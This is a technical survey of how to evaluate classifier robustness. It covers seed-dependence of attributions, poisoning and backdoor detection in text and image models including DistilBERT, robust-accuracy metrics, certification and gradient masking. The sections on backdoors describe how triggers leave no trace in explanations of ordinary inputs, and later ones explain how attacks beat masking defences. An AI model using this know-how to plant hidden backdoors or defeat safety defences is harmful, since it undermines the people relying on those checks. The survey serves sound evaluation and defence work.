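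Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this problem applies to correlated features in general. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking without ties can be faithful to both. They also find unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, found that changing the training set by one example, without changing the seed, also shifted neural networks' attributions. On a credit-risk dataset, models of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. The explanation method's random sampling seems to matter less. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five model seeds with five explainer seeds on data from online courses, and the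 model seeds caused far more variation.

A poisoning test therefore needs several clean models as a control. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, give a suitable measure, the anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the suspect model's explanation to those of the clean models) / (average distance between the clean models' explanations)

A score near 1 means that the suspect model differs from the clean ones about as much as they differ from each other.

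How far the score can rise depends on the explanation method. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, on the IMDb film reviews from two initialisations. They took the quarter of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest attributions from each model and measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They then repeated the comparison with a model whose final layers were random. Distance is one minus overlap, and the last column below divides the distance in the second comparison by the distance in the first.

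| Explanation method | Overlap, two trained models | Overlap, trained and random final layers | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75% | 23% | 3.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82% | 63% | 2.1 |
| Plain gradient | 78% | 71% | 1.3 |

With plain gradients, even random final layers raise the ratio only to 1.3, so a poisoned model would be hard to distinguish from a clean one. SHAP is usually more useful, but with RoBERTa, a larger language model, the SHAP overlap was 50% between the two trained models and 85% between the trained and random ones. One of the two trained models may have been unusual, which is a good reason to train more than two.

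The control also has to match the class under study. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models per task, changing only the seed. When one class of sentences contained "John" and the other "James", explanations were almost identical across models. When random words replaced "James", only the presence or absence of "John" determined the label. Attribution methods can't highlight an absent word, and for the class without "John", the correlation between each model's explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7, although every model could still classify the sentences perfectly.

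Changing the random seed does not change some simpler models. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) found in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* that logistic regression on linguistic features always reached the same solution and gave identical explanations. The control for such a model has to vary the data instead, for example by resampling the training examples. When poisoned examples are chosen at random, the evaluator should also redraw them, because one draw may be unusually harmful.

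Larger units can make explanations more stable. In *More Than Words* (2021), two BERT models trained on IMDb from different initialisations had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. For images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) scores regions instead of single pixels and correlates the scores of separately trained models. Two of its three correlation measures were highly stable across seeds.

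Caraker and colleagues recommend at least five models to test whether the order of two features is stable, and give a formula for how many to average:

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ², rounded up

Here Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features, and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. If σ equals Δ, three models are enough. If σ is three times Δ, the evaluator needs 25. If the gaps are normally distributed, these sample sizes leave at most a 5% chance that the averaged ranking is in the wrong order.

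### What random label flips do to a perfect learner

The effect of randomly flipping binary labels is easy to calculate. Let η be the true probability that a given review is positive. After the attacker flips a random share p of the labels, a label reads "positive" if the review is positive and its label survived, or if the review is negative and its label was flipped. The probability of a positive label is therefore

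(1 − p)η + p(1 − η) = p + (1 − 2p)η

A perfect learner with unlimited data would learn exactly this probability.

| Labels flipped | Learned probability | Clearly positive review (η = 0.95) | Clearly negative review (η = 0.05) | Attributions multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | η | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.3 + 0.4η | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.5η | 0.275 | 0.725 | −0.5 |

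With 30% of the labels flipped, a perfect learner still labels every review correctly, but with less confidence. At 50%, the labels carry no information. At 75%, the learner gets every clear case wrong, because flipping 75% of the labels is equivalent to swapping the names of the two classes and then flipping 25%. A learner that would score 90% with 25% of the labels flipped therefore scores 10% with 75% flipped.

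The same formula gives the last column. Poisoning rescales the learned probability and adds a constant, so it multiplies every SHAP value by 1 − 2p if the baseline data stay the same. An explanation should show the same words in the same order with smaller weights when p is 30%, and the same words with their signs reversed when p is 75%.

Real models are trained on limited data, and some memorise individual labels. Suppose a decision tree trained on clean data is right 70% of the time, and after poisoning it repeats whichever label it memorised. With 75% of labels flipped, its expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 40%. Memorising noise brings accuracy closer to 50%, but a model that learns anything from these labels should still score below 50%.

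### Seven text classifiers and three explanations

A study published in the journal Information in December 2025 ran this experiment on IMDb, which has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, split equally between positive and negative. The researchers trained seven classifiers and poisoned 30%, 50% or 75% of the training examples in one of three ways:

- Label flipping reversed the labels of randomly chosen reviews.
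- Data corruption added the phrase "lorem random brute flip zone" to randomly chosen reviews and left their labels alone.
- Adversarial insertion did the same with "but I hated every moment of it".

Each model was retrained on the poisoned data and its accuracy measured on clean reviews, using three seeds for most models and five for a Bayesian network. The accuracies below are for 75% label flipping.

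| Model | Reported accuracy | Does the arithmetic predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Below 25% | Yes |
| Decision tree | About 40% | Yes, if the tree memorises labels |
| Convolutional network | About 45% | Only that it is below 50% |
| Plain neural network | 70–80% | No |
| The same with regularisation | Slightly higher | No |
| Bayesian recurrent network | Above 85% | No |
| DistilBERT | Close to 90% | No |

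The researchers attribute the collapse of logistic regression to the fragility of shallow models. But a model that learned the flipped labels perfectly would score even lower, so the low score shows that logistic regression learned from its labels. The high scores are harder to explain. When three quarters of the labels are wrong, a model trained on them should learn to call positive reviews negative. Pretraining may help DistilBERT recognise praise, but its new output layer still has to learn from the labels which output means "positive". Perhaps these models were not trained on the flipped labels, or retraining started from weights already fitted to clean labels. Until someone rules out such errors, the ranking of architectures under 75% label flipping is not evidence of robustness.

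The 30% condition is more informative because a perfect learner would, in theory, lose no accuracy. Logistic regression scored about 72%, so any fall from its clean accuracy reflects how this model handles noisy labels and limited data.

Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. For logistic regression with 75% of labels flipped, a table shows that the model correctly classified 350 of 1,200 positive reviews and 1,080 of 1,800 negative ones. That is an accuracy of 48%, about twice the figure reported elsewhere for the same condition. The table's 3,000 reviews also don't match the test set, which has 25,000 reviews split evenly between positive and negative.

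The two attacks that add phrases should do little harm on clean test reviews. The researchers chose at random which training reviews to add them to, so neither phrase predicts a label, and the test reviews contain neither. The 45% accuracy of logistic regression under data corruption is therefore surprising. This attack also exposed some models to its phrase less than others, because the neural models that take word sequences as input cut long reviews (most of these models at 300 tokens), which removed the phrase from the end. Logistic regression and the decision tree used the full text.

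To see why the models failed, the researchers used LIME. They show three explanations, all of the same review and all at 75% poisoning:

- Logistic regression, trained on flipped labels, gave high weight to "movie", "book" and "view", and its predicted probability was close to chance.
- The convolutional network, trained with adversarial insertion, relied on "and", "comments" and "actually".
- The Bayesian network, trained with the same attack, spread its weight over words such as "comments", "authors" and "story" and classified the review correctly.

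From these, the researchers conclude that shallow models stop relying on sentiment, while the Bayesian network still relies on relevant words. Three explanations of one review are too few to support this conclusion. There is also no explanation from a clean model for comparison, so logistic regression might have given weight to "movie" even before the attack. Logistic regression was also attacked differently from the other two models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the poison. The researchers also interpret "comments" inconsistently, as uninformative in the convolutional network's explanation but relevant in the Bayesian network's.

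The example for logistic regression doesn't fit the model's reported accuracy either. A model that could no longer detect sentiment would score about 50%, so one that scores below 25% must still be using sentiment words, with their signs reversed. The explanation would fit the 48% figure better.

The researchers also suggest monitoring attributions as an early warning, because drift in them might reveal poisoning before accuracy noticeably falls. Explanations taken only at 75% poisoning cannot test this. A test would need to compare several clean and several poisoned models on many reviews, starting with low levels of poisoning.

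The same gap appears in a smaller experiment on network traffic. In *From Opacity to Clarity*, Sandeepa, Senevirathna and colleagues trained a three-class neural network on 279 examples with 22 features. They compared SHAP values from a clean model, a model trained with half the labels randomly flipped, and a model trained with 50% synthetic data designed to resemble the original. Flipping labels considerably changed the SHAP values of the most important features, while adding synthetic data changed the SHAP values little.

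With three classes, the correct label can still be the most common when half the labels are wrong, so the flipped data kept some signal. The comparison included no models retrained on clean data, and with only 279 examples, retraining alone might change SHAP values considerably. In Sandeepa and colleagues' results, SHAP clearly revealed only the attack that also sharply reduced accuracy, although they propose it as a way to detect attacks that predictions don't reveal.

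### Backdoors and explanations of ordinary inputs

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Suppose an attacker adds 5t to the score f of a clean model, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On ordinary inputs t is 0, so the scores and accuracy stay the same. If the baseline also lacks the trigger, the SHAP value of t is 0 and the other SHAP values are unchanged. The explanation is faithful for that input but contains no trace of the backdoor. When the trigger is present, the SHAP value of t is 5.

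Training a backdoor into a network with poisoned data may also change how the network handles ordinary inputs. Denain and Steinhardt tested this using, as controls, twelve clean image networks that differed only in their random seeds. They also trained six backdoored networks, which lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on clean images but misclassified almost every image containing the trigger. They counted a backdoored network as detected if its anomaly score, averaged over 50 ordinary images, was higher than that of every clean network.

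Integrated Gradients detected one of the six, which is weak evidence because a thirteenth clean network would have the highest score by chance about one time in thirteen. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, detected four, and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad image regions, detected three.

The results were much better on images with the trigger. A triggered image had a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one at least 94% of the time with each of the four attribution methods. But an evaluator who already has the trigger hardly needs an explanation to find the backdoor, because accuracy on those images is close to zero.

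Denain and Steinhardt also tested another form of data tampering by training three networks without any images of one class. None of their methods detected any of these networks from ordinary images. Accuracy on the missing class was zero, so a table of accuracy by class would have exposed the problem.

A model can also learn a trigger by accident. If every X-ray from one group of patients carries a hospital tag, the model may learn the tag instead of the anatomy, and the tag is then called a spurious signal. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) planted a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. It counted a model as dependent on the signal if adding the signal to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if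 the figure was below 10%.

Heatmaps show attributions as an image, and their similarity can be scored on a scale where 1 means identical. In a test using hand X-rays with a tag, Integrated Gradients heatmaps from a model that depended on the tag scored 0.67 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. Heatmaps from a normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46, so an evaluator could wrongly suspect that it used the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed dependence on blur.

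On images without the tag, the two models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.35. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations of such images would not alert a user to the problem. The score alone is not enough to establish this, because the measure does not compare two normal models with different seeds. If those also scored 0.35, the heatmaps would contain no visible sign of the tag, but if they scored 0.8, 0.35 would be a substantial drop.

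Their experiment with 200 people gives more direct evidence. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Among those who had not been warned about spurious signals, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Explanations made people a little more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the model. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV users clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model relies on concepts that the user names in advance, so it can only test for signals the user already suspects.

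Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether the information is missing from explanations or people fail to see it. They trained 100 models that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not, all from different initialisations. They then trained a separate classifier to identify a model's group from its explanations, using 70 models from each group for training and the other 30 for testing. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and seed variation could not help the classifier because both groups contained it.

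When a small square was planted in pictures of simple shapes, the classifier identified the type of model from Integrated Gradients heatmaps 80% of the time. Accuracy fell to 59% on images without the square from classes that had never carried it. On a second dataset, of three-dimensional shapes, accuracy reached 100%, even on images of this kind, where people could see nothing unusual.

The heatmaps therefore did contain information about the planted signal, but to extract it, Cardozo and colleagues needed 70 models known to rely on that signal. An evaluator who has one suspect model and doesn't know what the trigger looks like has no such examples to learn from.

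## Measuring how far performance falls

An evaluator records whether the model classified each test input correctly before and after an attack. The usual metrics all summarise these records, but they can give quite different impressions of the same results.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. For n inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, it is

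RA(ε) = (1/n) × (number of inputs with f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ within distance ε of xᵢ)

The unchanged input is one of the allowed x′, so an input the model already gets wrong counts as a failure at every budget. RA(0) is therefore the clean accuracy, and the curve cannot rise as the budget grows.

Attack success rate is less well defined because studies divide by different totals. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly before an attack and 45 after it. The attack also changes the predicted labels of 4 of the 10 inputs the model had already misclassified, but they remain misclassified.

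| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Success rate among inputs that were correct | 45 / 90 | 50% |
| Share of all inputs whose label changed | 49 / 100 | 49% |
| Error rate under attack | 55 / 100 | 55% |

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the attack success rate counts only inputs the model originally classified correctly. If it does, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. With a 50% success rate, a model with 90% clean accuracy has 45% robust accuracy, while a model with 60% clean accuracy has only 30%, so papers should report clean accuracy alongside the success rate.

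### The smallest successful change and the accuracy–budget curve

Attacks such as HopSkipJump measure the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one they can find. This distance is zero if the model already misclassifies the input. An attack with no budget limit should eventually succeed on every input, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead of the success rate. The median is usually easier to interpret, because a few very robust inputs can pull up the mean.

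These distances also give the accuracy–budget curve, since robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε. The median distance is the budget at which the curve passes 50%. An evaluator can draw the whole curve from one run by sorting the distances. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD need a separate run for each budget, although an adversarial input found at a small budget also counts at every larger one. For a poisoning attack, the horizontal axis is the poisoned share p, and each point requires training a new model.

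*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed these curves as a replacement for results at a single budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed how misleading results at a single budget can be. They compared four methods of training robust networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, came first at a budget of 1/255, with a robust accuracy of 62%, but last at 8/255, with 8%. Between the same budgets, a network trained to minimise a bound on its worst-case loss fell only from 57% to 27%. Both budgets are within the range that researchers commonly use for these images. Yet of 22 robustness papers from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one budget.

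Some of the curves also bent at about the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just beyond that budget for many inputs, which would improve the reported figure but do little for robustness in general.

### The Robustness Index

The Robustness Index (RI) reduces the curve to one number, the average accuracy between a budget of zero and a chosen maximum:

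RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

Rajhans and Khawarey introduced it in an earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026). They measured accuracy at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3. The trapezoidal rule joins these points with straight lines and takes the area underneath. When the budgets are equally spaced, this means adding up the accuracies, with the first and last at half weight, and dividing by the number of intervals.

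| Budget ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy of model B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

With a maximum budget of 0.3, the two invented models have the same RI:

RI(A) = (0.48 + 0.80 + 0.42 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.60

RI(B) = (0.40 + 0.66 + 0.52 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.60

But their curves cross between 0.1 and 0.2. Model A is 14 points better at a budget of 0.1, and model B is 24 points better at 0.3. The choice of maximum budget can also change which model ranks higher. A leads by 0.745 to 0.660 if the evaluator stops at 0.2, but B leads by 0.550 to 0.485 if the evaluator continues to 0.4. RI values are therefore comparable only when they use the same maximum budget and the same feature scaling.

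RI also rewards clean accuracy, because it equals clean accuracy minus the average accuracy lost under attack, which is 0.96 − 0.36 for A and 0.80 − 0.20 for B. On a test set split equally between phishing and legitimate pages, a classifier that labels every page "phishing" has an accuracy of 0.50 at every budget, so its RI is 0.50. That is higher than the RI of 0.362 for Rajhans and Khawarey's XGBoost model under Square Attack, even though that model has a clean accuracy of 0.981 on balanced phishing data.

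If accuracy never rises under attack, RI can't exceed clean accuracy, so comparing the two is an easy check on published figures. The earlier paper lists an adversarially trained intrusion classifier with a clean accuracy of 0.73 and RIs of 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. Either the clean accuracy or the RIs must be wrong, because an attack should not raise average accuracy from 0.73 to 0.92.

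### Combining attacks input by input

Robust accuracy is defined over every allowed change to an input, but an attack tries only some of them. If the attack fails, a better one might succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), which describes a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, points out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Exact methods therefore don't scale to large models in practice.

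The upper bound can be very loose. On the phishing data, the same XGBoost model had an RI of 0.98 under ZOO, 0.65 under HopSkipJump and 0.36 under Square Attack. The tightest of these bounds is 0.36, and the true value may be even lower.

Several attacks together give a tighter bound, provided the evaluator combines them for each input. Suppose a model classifies 100 inputs correctly, and two attacks each break 40 of them. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If they break the same 40 inputs, the combined figure is also 60%, but if the two sets don't overlap, only 20 inputs survive and robust accuracy is 20%. An attacker can try both methods on every input, so the correct formula takes the worst result for each input before averaging:

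RA = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ 1[f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

Here a(xᵢ) is the output of attack a, and 1[…] is 1 if the model is still right and 0 otherwise. The evaluator needs to save the outcome of every attack on every input, because the overlap between attacks' successes can't be recovered from averages. Running the attacks in sequence, as AutoAttack does, saves computation because each attack runs only on the inputs that all earlier attacks failed to break.

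Random restarts of one attack combine in the same way. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack against a network on their leaderboard, and the network's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% with one random starting point to 7.4% with 30.

Carlini and colleagues add that this method avoids contradictory rankings. Rajhans and Khawarey's results on the UNSW-NB15 network traffic data include such a contradiction. XGBoost was more robust than a random forest, another kind of tree ensemble, under Square Attack (RIs of 0.299 and 0.184), but the random forest was more robust under HopSkipJump (0.844 and 0.806). Combining the attacks would give each model a single figure, but only for inputs tested with both, and HopSkipJump ran on a smaller sample.

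### Certified lower bounds

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's prediction for an input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen budget. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

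A linear model is easy to certify. The weights and score of the three-feature model are enough to prove that no L-infinity change below about 0.17 can flip the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe how to extend this idea to neural networks. A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its outputs can change as the input moves. If L applies to distances measured in L2, the certified radius is

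r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

With scores of 2.0 and 1.3 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes only one run of the model, but L has to be known. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound on L, but for an ordinary network this bound is usually so large that the certified radius is too small to be of much use. Researchers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1 and train them to produce large gaps between scores.

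Brau and colleagues compare this approach with two others:

- Formal verification computes how far the scores can move within the budget. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) certifies an image only if the correct class is provably ahead of every other class. Exact verification is too slow for large networks, so most verifiers use faster, looser bounds and leave some robust inputs uncertified.
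- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The same study used 10,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to the original network on its own.

A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. The prediction may still be wrong, so certified accuracy also requires the correct label. Carlini and colleagues stress that certifying one set of examples guarantees nothing about any others.

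The gap between the bounds is sometimes tiny. One network on the leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its robustness is known almost exactly, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For networks not trained for certification, lower bounds are often far below the true value. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Readers can also use the last two to check for errors, since accuracy under attack can't be below certified accuracy if both are correct.

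### Sample size, pairing and seeds

Test inputs are a sample, so robust accuracy has a margin of error. For a measured accuracy p on n inputs, the usual approximation to the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 120 inputs, 6 with 300 and 1 with 10,000. Rajhans and Khawarey used 120 inputs for HopSkipJump and 300 for their other attacks on tree models. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's lead of about 4 points under HopSkipJump could therefore easily be due to chance, while XGBoost's lead of 11.5 points under Square Attack probably isn't. The formula for the margin is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on none of 300 inputs, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true success rate could be as high as about 1%.

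Comparing two models takes fewer inputs if the evaluator tests both on the same ones. Suppose model C withstands an attack on 165 of 300 inputs and model D on 150, a difference of 5 points. If they were tested on separate samples, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points. If they were tested on the same 300 inputs, the difference would depend only on the inputs where one model withstands the attack and the other fails. If C alone withstands it on 25 inputs and D alone on 10, the margin falls to about 4 points, and C's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

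For RI and other metrics without a simple formula, the evaluator can use the bootstrap. This means drawing n inputs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recomputing the metric, and doing this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The evaluator has to keep each input's results at all budgets together, because an input that fails at a small budget also fails at larger ones. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) used the bootstrap to confirm that an attack on a credit-scoring network did more damage than sampling error could explain.

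None of this accounts for retraining. Rajhans and Khawarey's main results come from single runs, but they repeated two comparisons with five seeds, each of which set the data split, the model's initial state and the choice of test inputs. On the phishing data, XGBoost's RI was on average 0.575 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack (standard deviation 0.029), compared with 0.618 higher in the single run. The gap is clearly real, but it was somewhat larger in the single run than it typically is.

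### What accuracy hides

Accuracy counts every error equally. For example, suppose an email filter receives 900 legitimate emails and 100 malicious ones. Before the attack, it blocks 20 legitimate emails and misses 10 malicious ones, so its accuracy is 97%. The attacker alters only the malicious emails, and the filter now misses 70 of them. Accuracy is still 91%, but the false negative rate, the share of malicious emails that get through, has risen from 10% to 70%.

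A cost formula makes the difference visible. With FP for the number of false positives (legitimate emails blocked), FN for the number of false negatives, and c for the cost of each error:

cost = c_FP × FP + c_FN × FN

If a missed malicious email counts 50 times as much as a blocked legitimate one, the weighted error total rises from 520 to 3,520. Both error counts depend on the filter's threshold, so a comparison should either keep the threshold fixed or report how it changed. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

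An attack can also damage a model's probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability turn out as predicted. To measure this, the evaluator groups predictions of similar confidence into bins B₁ to B_M and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

In Baviskar's experiment, PGD with a budget of 0.05 lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 74.3% and AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, and raised expected calibration error from 0.045 to 0.081. A bank that uses the model's probabilities to set prices or reserves would be affected even where the predicted label stayed the same.

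Baviskar also reports a 5% rise in the portfolio's expected loss, but calculates it from the model's own default probabilities, so the attack raised the estimate without changing the loans. The attack pushed each prediction away from the correct answer, which makes reliable borrowers look riskier. Real applicants would try to look safer, which would lower the estimated loss while the bank's real risk grew.

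Averages over classes can also hide weaknesses. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely between classes, with an especially large drop for pictures of deer. Most of the robust models they examined were also underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for a normally trained network.

### How RobustBench reports results

RobustBench ranks image classifiers at fixed budgets. Its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. Other columns give the architecture, any extra training data and a warning if the AutoAttack result may be unreliable. To keep results comparable, the benchmark excludes models that have zero gradients, make random predictions or run an optimisation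 for each input.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Normally trained network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ranking uses the best known figure, which changes which model is first. MeanSparse, an operation that filters out small variations inside the network, seemed to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%, until an attack adapted to it reduced the figure to 73.10%. Its figure on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard fell in the same way, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The neural ODE model lost seven points when evaluators attacked the network it was based on and used the resulting inputs against it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy,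 which is correct only for the AutoAttack column.

The top two models now differ by 0.61 points, or 61 of the 10,000 test images. The margin of error for each is about 0.9 points. However, one network is a modified version of the other, so they probably fail on many of the same images, and a paired comparison might separate them. The leaderboard's totals are not enough to make that comparison.

The leaderboard also does not show how much clean accuracy each model lost when it was made robust. Bunzel calculated this for 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards. Compared with undefended networks of the same architecture, the average loss ranged from 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget to 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

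## Checking that the attack itself works

An accuracy–budget curve shows only whether an attack found an error. If the attack fails on an input, that input counts as correctly classified, whether the model is robust there or the attack was too weak. For example, the three-feature model's label flips at a budget of about 0.17. If a programming mistake stops the attack from moving any feature by more than 0.05, the score never falls below 0.425, and the curve stays flat at every budget the evaluator tries, so the model appears as robust as one that can't be fooled at those budgets.

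Overestimates of this kind are common. Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 published models with AutoAttack, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. For 13 models, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

### Gradient masking

White-box attacks follow the gradient, so anything that spoils the gradient weakens them. Under gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to the attacker, but adversarial inputs still exist within the perturbation budget.

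Rescaling a model's score is enough to make FGSM fail. Suppose we multiply the three-feature model's score by 100 and convert it to a probability with the S-shaped function from logistic regression, which changes none of the labels. At the original input, the scaled score is 60, and the probability of "positive" differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁶. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this probability to exactly 1, so the computed gradient of the loss is zero. FGSM adds ε times the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it returns the input unchanged at every budget, even though a perturbation of 0.17 still flips the label. Dividing the score by 100 before computing the loss makes the attack work again.

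Croce and Hein found the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD had little effect. The attack became far more effective once they divided the logits by a constant, which does not change any prediction.

Gradient masking also has other causes:

- **Flat steps.** Suppose a defence rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring it. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect on the score, and the gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the score but leave it out when computing the gradient. This trick, called BPDA, recovers the weights (2, −1, 0.5).
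- **Randomness.** If the model adds fresh noise to each input, the gradient differs from run to run. The attacker can average it over many runs. Croce and Hein used 20 per step.
- **Training against a weak attack.** A network trained on FGSM inputs can become robust, or it can learn a loss surface on which FGSM's single step leads nowhere useful. Both lower the training loss.
- **Deliberate design.** One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input alter which outputs survive, so the network's scores jump about and the gradient says little about where they will go next.

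### Checks from the 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist for finding weak attacks. They included each item because it would have revealed flaws in several published evaluations they knew of. Most of the checks compare two results where it is known in advance which should be higher.

| Check | Why a sound attack should pass |
|---|---|
| An iterative attack does at least as much damage as a single-step one | It can take the same step and then improve on it |
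| A larger budget gives a higher success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed |
| Without a budget limit, accuracy falls to zero | The attacker can replace the input with one from another class |
| White-box attacks beat score-based and label-based ones | The white-box attacker has the same information and more |
| Doubling the number of steps finds no more errors | Otherwise the search stopped too early |
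| Random search finds nothing that the attack missed | A directed search should beat guessing |

The check without a budget limit does not require a second attack. The evaluator extends the accuracy–budget curve to larger budgets until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, the attack is faulty. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget.

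Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing white-box attacks with other attacks on individual inputs as well as on averages, because there should be very few inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. If there are many, the model is probably masking its gradients. Transfer attacks are also useful here because they are built on a substitute model that lacks the defence, so the masking doesn't affect them.

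The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues see little point in a threat model that allows an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000. Iterative attacks should also start from several random points, and at least ten starting points have worked well in earlier studies.

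For random search, the suggested scale is about a hundred inputs and a few hundred thousand random samples. The search starts far from the original input and, after each success, tries only smaller changes.

Another check is to attack a model that should be easy to break, such as the same network without its defence. If the attack fails, its code is at fault. For tabular data, a linear model trained on the same features is an even better control, because the largest possible drop in its score can be calculated exactly. The score should fall by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as long as no feature reaches the limit of its allowed range. An attack that achieves a smaller drop is not using its full budget.

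Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would probably pass every item on the list, and that some of the strongest known defences do not pass them all. Croce and Hein add that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines produced poor evaluations.

### When PGD lost to FGSM

Rajhans and Khawarey's results fail the check that an iterative attack should be at least as strong as a single-step one. Their neural network classified about 91% of phishing data correctly before any attack. At ε = 0.3, accuracy fell to 30% under single-step FGSM but only to 72% under iterative PGD. PGD was also weaker on network traffic from UNSW-NB15.

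They attributed this to the projection, which they think makes PGD more conservative. But their ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.10. With a budget of 0.10 or more, a run that starts from the original input can't exceed the budget, so the projection does nothing.

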